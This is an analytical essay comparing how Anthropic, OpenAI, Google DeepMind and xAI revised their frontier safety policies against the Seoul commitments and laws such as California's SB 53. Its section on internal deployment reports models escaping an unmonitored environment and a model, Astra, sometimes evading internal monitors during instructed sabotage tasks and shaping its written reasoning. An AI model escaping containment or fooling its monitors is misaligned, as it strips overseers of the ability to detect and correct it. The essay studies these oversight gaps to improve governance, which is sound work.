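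Amodei called the actions "voluntary and unilateral" and hoped to formalise them over time. He also stressed that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. The word "voluntary" is consistent with Anthropic's policy, because its firmest rule on delay applies only when there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. That evidence would have been hard to find with OpenAI releasing models like Astra, and without it a pause is optional.

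The policy therefore allowed the November decision but did not require it. Anthropic's finding on 10 November that it had met its AI-research threshold may have contributed, since it would be odd to announce that research was speeding up dangerously and then change nothing. Sacks' dare and the calls in Washington for new restrictions may also have contributed. Anthropic had just signed the Paris Declaration, but its developers' paragraph contains no promise to delay training.

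Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A delay until January is a much smaller step, and its value depends on what Anthropic does with the time. The most useful evidence would be a list of the safety and security problems it wanted to fix, followed by a statement in January of which ones it had fixed. If training resumes on schedule and the company publishes neither, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the decision to resume depended on fixing those problems.

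### Late and missing cards in 2025

A release cannot be compared with the written policy when there is no model card, and several important models came out without one in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025. When TechCrunch asked about the missing model card, Google said it had already done safety testing and would publish a card when the model became generally available.

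A short model card followed about three weeks later. Experts told TechCrunch that it was sparse and noted that it did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework. In an August 2025 open letter, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the UK institute, had examined the model.

Google's first reply was weak, because people could already use the model and the label "experimental" does not make a risky answer any safer. But Google may have tested the model before deployment and only published the results late, so the late model card does not prove that it broke the Seoul clause on assessing a model before deployment. The clauses on publication are a better basis for a complaint, but they set no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so critics could more easily show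 that Google was slow than that it breached them.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate card. OpenAI's head of safety systems added that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3, a more capable model that the company released with a system card two days later. OpenAI's argument is stronger than Google's because the Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, and GPT-4.1 arguably wasn't one.

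OpenAI decided for itself whether GPT-4.1 counted as a frontier model, and without test results, outsiders had little evidence to dispute that decision. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework came out one day after GPT-4.1's release, so anyone comparing the release with OpenAI's policy has to use the first version.

Both companies then published more. In May 2025, OpenAI opened an online hub with safety test results for its main models, including GPT-4.1. Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November with a model card and a separate report on how it had applied its framework. By the time of Astra, OpenAI was publishing a very long card on release day. Criticism may have helped. But California has required large developers to publish such reports at release since January 2026, and the law better explains why cards after that date came out on time.

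### Internal deployment

A company that never publicly releases a model may never publish a card for it, even if its staff use it widely. This was the more serious gap in 2026. OpenAI's framework has rules for development and internal use, but the company had applied its strongest everyday protections to customer use. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that, according to retrospective tests, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, in which models escaped from an environment without those safeguards.

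Monitoring had the same gap. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal deployments and training runs it considered most dangerous. This approach depends on the company correctly identifying which ones those are.

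When a company decides how closely to watch a model based on an estimate of its abilities, the more it underestimates the model, the less it supervises it. Staff can finish their tests before a public release gives outsiders access, but the model can already be dangerous inside the company while they are testing it.

OpenAI's new rules are a real improvement. They require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI aims for the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing when in doubt is unusual among the gates in these policies. The company estimates that monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing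 power as running the models being monitored.

The rule still depends on someone's estimate of whether a new model is as capable as Sol. If OpenAI wrongly judges a model to be slightly less capable, that model could again run without monitoring. Applying the rule to every model that can use tools would close this gap but cost more.

OpenAI now also requires a model at Astra's level to pass alignment tests before staff can use it. Astra was then deployed on a restricted basis before more employees got it as a coding agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls this process "blocking", so a bad result should keep staff from using the model. The system card describes the process but doesn't give the date staff first used Astra, so outsiders can't check whether the tests came first.

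Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read the model's written reasoning, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there. In tests by the UK institute, Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93 per cent of cases, against 48 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, the model could sometimes evade the internal monitors. Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol in OpenAI's tests, so it seems better behaved, but any misbehaviour would be harder to detect.

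Anthropic's November announcement included a different kind of internal gate, a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research to improve later models. This addresses the period that public-release gates miss, and outsiders could check it if Anthropic published both dates. But the wait is useful only if someone examines the model during it and can extend it. Lotz describes the rule as experimental and mentions no test that the model must pass before the 14 days are up.

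## Comparing successive versions of a policy

A safety framework that fulfilled a promise in 2024 may no longer do so in 2026. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in just under three years, and OpenAI has already replaced its framework once and is now rewriting the replacement. Anyone who finds a useful rule in one version therefore needs to check that it is still in the next.

### How to read a redline

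Many of the marks in a redline are only matters of style. For the rest, it helps to imagine a specific model or incident and work out what the company would have had to do under each version. Each change then falls into one of four groups:

- It is stronger if the company must now do something that it could have skipped before.
- It is weaker if the company can now skip something that it had to do before.
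- It is clearer if every case comes out the same, but readers had disagreed about the old wording.
- It is a move if the rule is now in another document. It may only be a goal there, or someone more junior may be able to change it.

The tracer then finds the clause in the declaration that the old wording implemented, checks whether the new wording still implements it, and looks at what happened in the weeks before the change. A company that loosens a threshold just after a model came close to it has more to explain than one that does so when no model is near it. But a company can also learn that it wrote a threshold badly when a model comes close to it.

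Sometimes there is no redline. Anthropic links to one for version 2.2 and for each update since 3.0, but understandably not for 3.0 itself, which it calls a comprehensive rewrite, since nearly all the text would have been marked as changed. Readers therefore have to trace the most important revision by hand. GovAI's comparison of versions 2.2 and 3.0 is a good place to start.

Companies also summarise their own changes. Anthropic keeps a changelog at the back of its policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on policy changes since the previous report. Such summaries save time but can make a change look smaller than it is. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), "separate internal reviewers" had to criticise each draft risk report. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company promises only to ask for comprehensive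 internal feedback. Six people who write a report and comment on one another's chapters might satisfy the new wording but not the old. The change probably came with version 3.1, which Anthropic described in the changelog as mostly clarification.

The table sorts the main changes between version 2.2 (May 2025) and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

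| Change in Anthropic's policy | Version | Group | Seoul paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards | 3.0 | Weaker | IV |
| Makes protection of model weights against state-level thieves an industry recommendation | 3.0 | Weaker | III |
| Drops the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher | 3.0 | Weaker | II |
| Adds regular risk reports | 3.0 | Stronger | VII |
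| Adds a roadmap of safety goals | 3.0 | Stronger, but not binding | V |
| Stops requiring separate internal reviewers | Probably 3.1 | Weaker | VI |
| States that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances | 3.1 | Clearer | IV |
| Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | 3.2 | Stronger | VIII |
| Rewords the threshold for novel weapons | 3.3 | Stronger on harm, weaker on help | II |
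| Rewords the threshold for AI research | 3.1 and 3.4 | Mostly clearer | II |
| Guarantees complete risk reports to at least 200 staff, no longer to all with regular clearance | 3.4 | Weaker | VI |
| Requires public notice of redactions | 3.4 | Stronger, though already the practice | VII |

Counting the rows in each group would be misleading, because the first row matters more than several of the others together.

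### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic originally wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quoted the sentence after the company dropped the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still featured the promise prominently, calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic removed this language in version 3.0.

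Anthropic's old promise to pause had an exception, which GovAI traced through the footnotes. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the American government to act. The promise had therefore become conditional by October 2024, sixteen months before Anthropic dropped it.

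Version 3.0 changed the default, so that uncertainty about competitors leaves Anthropic free to continue instead of requiring it to stop. Suppose a model reaches a threshold, Anthropic lacks adequate safeguards for it, and nobody can tell how careful its competitors are. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to stop unless it could show that a competitor was ahead and careless. Since version 3.0, it has had to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, or strong evidence that all its close competitors can argue convincingly that they have contained the risk. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

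In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. It explained that it had always been free to do so and was only stating this more clearly. That is correct, since the sentence allows a pause but doesn't require one. GovAI also found it unclear whether Anthropic would stop if it could not carry out even the more modest plans it still commits to on its own.

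Anthropic used this freedom in November 2026, when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though it had no duty to pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. This was a considerable effort, but the next version of the policy may not mention any of it.

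One promise to stop now appears outside the policy, in Amodei's November essay. He wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This goes further than the old promise to pause, since it would end the work altogether, but it depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe. It is also easier to abandon, because a chief executive can replace it by writing another essay, whereas Anthropic's board must approve any change to the policy and the company must record it.

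### What the roadmap and risk reports added

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still makes this distinction. In November, Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and Nolan noted that Anthropic itself would try waiting 14 days. A reader who saw only the proposal could easily think Anthropic planned the longer wait for itself.

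Anthropic's own plan includes the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but achievable and says they are "not hard commitments", though it will try to avoid making a goal easier just because it can't meet it. For someone tracing the policy, a dated goal that isn't binding can be more useful than a binding promise with no date, because once the date passes, everyone can see whether the company met the goal.

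In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that finds ways around the safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the same work. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The page keeps the original wording, so readers can check that Anthropic did not weaken the goal. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and GovAI's main reservation about the roadmap was that the company sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

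The roadmap may also show what Anthropic will revise next. As of October, the company planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

The risk reports are probably the most valuable addition. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and say when it considers a risk high in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. METR could catch the difference between the public and private versions of the August report only because Anthropic had to write it.

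The reports' scope has narrowed since February, however. Under version 3.0, a report had to cover any internal model that could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models, including biological risks. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to include an internal model only if its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in an earlier report. An internal model that was much better at biology, but no more autonomous than its predecessors, would have been covered in February and might not be now. Its biological risks are admittedly smaller while only employees can use it. In the changelog, Anthropic mentioned a new cut-off date and a refined approach to updates on single models, but not this narrowing.

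### How Anthropic reworded its thresholds

Version 2.2 had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic then had to make an affirmative case, a written argument that it had identified and reduced the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. A model reached the higher threshold if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. In version 3.0, Anthropic kept only the higher threshold, described as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

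The timing of this change is troubling because Anthropic dropped the lower threshold, and with it the duty to make an affirmative case, two weeks after conceding that the threshold was becoming hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6. The company's sabotage report on that model and its later risk reports still cover some of what an affirmative case would have included.

The later changes to this threshold look more innocent. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that the pace of AI progress itself had to double, not just researchers' productivity. In version 3.4, it excluded cases where progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the old pace. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but progress has not accelerated, and the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing AI progress. Version 3.0 probably didn't cover such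 cases either, so "clearer" seems the right label for this change. Four months after the update, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, so it probably hadn't reworded the text to avoid meeting it.

The new wording also made that announcement possible. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would have had to decide whether a particular model could double the pace of progress. Under version 3.4, the company only has to expect the doubling. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, noted that Anthropic had concluded just a day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner thought both statements could be true because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The announcement therefore did not by itself trigger an outside review, although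 the Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request one.

In version 3.0, Anthropic set separate thresholds for novel and non-novel biological and chemical weapons, and removed radiological and nuclear weapons and its references to cyberattacks. GovAI noted that Anthropic gave no reason for these removals, and that cyber had never been a formal category, only something the company was assessing. So even the old policy had no threshold that would have required Anthropic to hold back its Mythos models because of their hacking skills.

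Anthropic reworded the novel-weapons threshold again in version 3.3. The old wording covered models that significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new wording requires more help, since the model must stand in for a scarce specialist, but less damage, since a weapon comparable to COVID-19 is enough. Two invented models illustrate the difference:

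| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Helps such a team a lot, but can't replace the specialist; weapon far worse than COVID-19 | Over | Under |
| Replaces the specialist; weapon about as bad as COVID-19 | Under | Over |

Neither version is stricter in every respect. Anthropic said the new wording better matches the threat it worries about, and measuring scarce expertise does seem more sensible than measuring general helpfulness. But the change took effect on 26 May 2026, shortly before the company opened a Mythos-class model to general users in June. A useful question for Anthropic is whether that model would also have been below the old threshold.

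### OpenAI's clause on competitors and its unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, allowed further development of a model only if its risk after safeguards was rated High or lower. Version 2, published in April 2025, weakened this rule by requiring OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model only until it has specified the safeguards.

In the same revision, for example, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its tracked risks and planned to handle it through its usage policies and its guidelines for how models behave. Those documents may work well, but they contain no capability threshold or gate, so in practice the Seoul promise to set thresholds no longer applies to persuasion. OpenAI was free to make this choice because the signatories had never named persuasion as a risk that a framework must cover.

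In April 2025, OpenAI also added a clause that lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI must publicly announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the other developer.

Suppose a competitor releases a model that can help novices make known biological weapons, with no filters. OpenAI has a similar model and could argue that weakening its own filters would add little harm, because anyone who wants such help can already get it. That argument is reasonable for a single decision, but a third company could then reason the same way about OpenAI. The total risk could rise a lot even if every company correctly judged its own contribution to be small. The duty to stay more protective than the other developer slows this down but doesn't prevent it, because a filter that stops very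 little is still more protective than no filter.

The public announcement lets readers trace when the clause is used. If the safeguards for a High model become lighter from one system card to the next and OpenAI has announced no adjustment, the company should be able to point to another part of the framework that allowed the change.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to Constantin, the company thought the document, mostly written in December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had warned that Astra might be Critical, the framework's top level, so that level had only just begun to matter. The timing resembles that of Anthropic's February rewrite, but OpenAI tightened its monitoring and security at the same time, so it was not using the rewrite as a reason to do less.

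It is not clear whether OpenAI had published the new framework by early December. The company still used version 2's Critical threshold to classify Astra in September. Its document of 18 November on managing frontier risk described separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, which may be part of the new framework, but it doesn't establish that version 2 has been replaced. Until a dated successor appears on OpenAI's own site, version 2 is the safer text to cite. When one appears, the first passages to compare are the halt at Critical, the clause on competitors and the definition of Critical itself. If OpenAI adds a level above Critical and moves the halt up to it, the framework would look more complete, but a model like Astra would no longer trigger a halt.

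### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. It published the first version a few days before the Seoul meeting and has revised it three times. Version 2 (February 2025) recommended a level of security for each capability threshold. Version 3 (September 2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal deployments. Version 3.1 (April 2026) added the earlier warning levels. Nearly all these changes strengthen the framework by the test of imagining a specific model, because they cover models that the first version would have missed.

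In version 2, Google also wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, a qualification that is easy to overlook among the additions. This came a year before Anthropic's rewrite and attracted much less criticism, perhaps because Google had never promised to pause as plainly as Anthropic had. A company that promises less at the start has less to remove later, so a comparison showing few deletions is not in itself a sign of a strong policy.

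xAI's first revision was from a draft to a finished policy. The draft of February 2025 covered only future models that were not yet in development, and xAI promised to update it within three months. It took six. The numerical limits in the final policy, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, should make later redlines easy to read. If the limit became 1 in 10, everyone would see that the rule was weaker. But xAI could also keep the limit and change the questions, so a tracer needs to save the description of the test along with the number.

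### Corrections or retreats

Anthropic argues for revising its policy on the grounds that it wrote the original rules before it had evidence about the risks. When it published the first version in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available before such studies could finish. A threshold is a poor trigger for a costly step like a pause if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it.

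The old rules may also have discouraged honesty. GovAI pointed out that declaring a threshold crossed would have imposed very expensive duties on Anthropic, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. Researchers at GovAI disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer it to a promise Anthropic would probably have avoided keeping by using the exception for competitors.

The critics object that readers had understood the promise as unconditional. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, partly conceded this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy but was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. In the discussion of his piece on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had talked about revising the policy as they learned more, but had definitely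 not said that it depended on other companies adopting one too. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises from any AI company worthless.

Anthropic kept one costly rule in its policy when the rule began to apply. The policy required stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons once the company could no longer rule out that its models needed those safeguards. Anthropic built filters to meet this requirement, activated them in May 2025 and still maintains them.

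But Anthropic also loosened its requirements at about the same time. Under version 2.2, which took effect that same month, its security no longer had to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. Previously, the exemption had covered only insiders working for a highly capable state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of users was the greater danger, which is plausible. In March 2025 it had also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Both changes are small and have decent explanations, but each came shortly before the rule would have become inconvenient.

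The pause promise is different because Anthropic removed it without ever using it. The company's main argument was that if careful developers stop alone, careless ones will set the pace. But its own training delay in November weakens this argument. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If work on security and alignment justifies losing six weeks, stopping alone can achieve something. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent after the announcement, so investors did not obviously punish it for the delay, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

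The argument is stronger against a long or open-ended pause, which could make a company lose its place at the frontier. Whether that would be a loss for safety depends on how much good the company does there. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the benefits of Anthropic's lead outweigh its harms, because the company pushes others to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even the best current practices badly inadequate.

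The Seoul commitments support Anthropic on one point, because they let companies change their approach if they publicly explain why. Anthropic published its reasons on the day version 3.0 took effect. Its changes to tests, reports and the wording of thresholds fit this permission well, since the science had advanced.

Paragraph IV is harder to reconcile with the rewrite. The companies committed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, and the paragraph makes no exception for what competitors do. It is meant for the extreme case, so it would never require anything if a company could remove its stopping rule as that case approached. Anthropic also can't change a declaration that nineteen other companies signed by editing its own policy, so it is still bound by paragraph IV as much as the other signatories are. It would be fair to record that Anthropic's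 policy carried out the paragraph, with an exception, until February 2026 and has done so only in limited circumstances since. That isn't evidence of a breach, because nobody has shown that Anthropic went ahead with a model whose risks it judged to be above its thresholds.

Paragraph II lets companies base their thresholds on "other relevant risk factors", and Anthropic and OpenAI could reply that competitors' behaviour is such a factor. A risk would then be intolerable only if it added enough to the risks that already existed. The wording allows this, but the threshold would rise whenever a competitor behaved badly, and the signatories are very unlikely to have wanted the least careful developer to set the limit for everyone.

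A company could keep the freedom to correct its rules and still make the stopping rule credible. It could publish any weaker wording months before it takes effect, and apply it only to models it has not yet started to train. Anthropic currently has to publish a new version only by the day it takes effect, so it could find that a model is close to a threshold, reword the threshold and release the model under the new wording in the same week.

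## What changes when a law requires the policy

A company that breaks a voluntary safety policy risks little more than embarrassment. Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine the largest developers if they don't follow the safety frameworks they publish. This is the second route from a declaration to a procedure, in which companies adopt a practice voluntarily and lawmakers then require it.

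The California legislature described this route in the findings of Senate Bill 53. According to the findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but not all of them reported enough. The findings don't mention Seoul, but the Seoul deadline probably helped make frameworks normal and so contributed indirectly to the law. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

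### What the rules require and when they apply

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use.

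New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version, which is much closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026. Davis Polk says large developers will have to implement, publish and follow a framework from 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add rules.

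The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers can show that they do so by following a voluntary code of practice, whose safety and security chapter contains the details on frameworks. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them with fines a year later. Only models already on the market before August 2025 have longer, until August 2027. Readers could confuse these dates with the widely reported delay to a different part of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems. Those are systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, or parts of regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July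 2026, reports that an amendment that month postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Framework | Published in full, apart from redactions | Published | Goes to the EU's AI Office; public summary where needed to limit risk |
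| Following one's own framework | Required | Required | Required of signatories |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Internal use | Confidential summary to the state, by default every three months | Similar to California | Part of the risk assessment for models offered in the EU |
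| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's legislature originally provided for fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The American maximums are now tiny relative to the revenue of the companies concerned. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of its revenue, for one violation in California.

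The internal-use reports cover a risk that system cards often miss, but they won't much help someone tracing procedures from outside the company. They go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report on serious incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

SB 53, rather than a declaration, may also explain some company procedures. The law requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers or violations, and to share those reports with officers and directors every quarter. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board on noncompliance reports fit that requirement, so researchers should check when the updates began before attributing them to the Seoul or Paris summits.

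### Which Seoul promises became duties

The table compares the Seoul clauses on thresholds, governance and transparency with the matching legal duties. The last two rows cover promises that lawmakers mostly or entirely left out.

| Seoul clause | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds (II) | Describe how the company sets and assesses them | Similar; the regulator can add rules | Define measurable risk tiers and justify which risks are acceptable |
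| Governance (VI) | Describe internal governance practices | Similar | Assign responsibilities and provide suitable staff, money and computing power |
| Transparency (VII) | Publish the framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | Publish the framework and file disclosures | Report to the AI Office; publish summaries where needed |
| Not developing or deploying (IV) | **Not taken up** | **Not taken up** | Proceed only if the company finds the risks acceptable |
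| Continued investment (V) | **Not taken up** | **Not taken up** | **Not taken up** |

SB 53 fills one gap in the Seoul text, which never defined how much harm counts as severe. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage, in one of several listed ways. An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people would meet California's definition but not the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. That may be one reason OpenAI wrote a separate document for the law. But lawmakers left each company to decide how likely such an incident must be before adding safeguards.

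The largest omission from both laws is a requirement to halt. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version, rewritten to follow California's law, has no such ban. In both states, a company must halt only if its own framework requires it.

A California court could therefore enforce a company's stopping rule, but the company can also remove the rule. It has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. SB 53 doesn't require notice before a change, so a developer could release a model under a reworded threshold and publish the new wording three weeks later. The developer might then have to argue about which version applied at the release.

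### The incentive to write vaguely

Suppose two developers skip a biology test before releasing a model. The first had promised in its framework to run the test on every new model and withhold any that scored above 50 per cent. The second had promised to assess its models "as appropriate". The first has broken its framework and could face a fine. The second probably hasn't, although it did no more testing. A lawyer reviewing the first company's next framework would therefore have reason to suggest vaguer wording.

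But a company can also face a fine under SB 53 for publishing a framework that doesn't meet the law's requirements, so an almost empty one is risky too. How much detail is enough is still undecided. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, lists this among the choices California makes at the start of implementation. If the state accepts "as appropriate" as a description, companies that draft their frameworks carefully will be at a disadvantage. New York's new office could reduce the problem by setting a minimum level of detail before companies get used to loose wording.

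The frameworks written since the law took effect give mixed evidence. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, and in some respects it is more specific than the voluntary policy. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control), with different safeguards for each tier.

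These are the same four risks that the EU code requires its signatories to assess. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the document it wrote for regulators includes a closely related risk. By the test of borrowed wording, this is good evidence that European rules broadened the company's policy.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite looks more like a response to the incentive. It removed the promise to pause and came less than two months after SB 53 took effect. But Anthropic gave other reasons, and OpenAI and Google had already added clauses about competitors that loosened their policies before California passed the law in September 2025. Legal risk may have encouraged Anthropic's softer wording, but it can't explain the whole trend.

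Anthropic and OpenAI each now have one document for regulators and another for their original voluntary policy. This could protect ambitious promises, since a company can keep them out of the text that a court would enforce, but it could also leave them with no legal force. The separation may not hold, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls them, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition.

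SB 53 doesn't require developers below the revenue limit to publish a framework, so they would make a useful comparison. If only the larger companies' policies become vaguer over the next few years, the law will be a more likely cause.

### Two complaints about OpenAI

The Midas Project, which had graded the Seoul signatories in 2025, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53 in February 2026. It claimed that OpenAI had released its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework called for. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyber risk, which under the framework meant guarding against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

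OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined High cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It had explained this reading in the model's system card. OpenAI's tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy, though the company conceded it had no definitive way to measure it.

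Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

OpenAI's staff may have always intended this reading, but a company that can explain what its rule means in the same week it releases a model has nearly as much freedom as one that can rewrite the rule. OpenAI gave its explanation in a system card and left the framework unchanged. Under SB 53, the company had to publish a modified framework and its reasons within 30 days if this was a material change, but had nothing to justify if it was only a clarification. The February dispute is therefore the best evidence so far that ambiguous wording is useful to a company, although it doesn't show that OpenAI wrote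 the rule ambiguously on purpose.

The second complaint, in September, is harder to answer. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, although OpenAI had promised in its May framework to publish tiers for each new model. OpenAI again said it was confident that it was complying. It told Nolan and Forlini that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices align with regulation.

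This reply is somewhat persuasive for cyber risk, because OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, which closely matches the newer document's top cyber tier. It is much weaker for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess as a separate category. OpenAI published many alignment tests for Astra, but a reader can't tell which tier they led to, or whether anyone at the company chose one.

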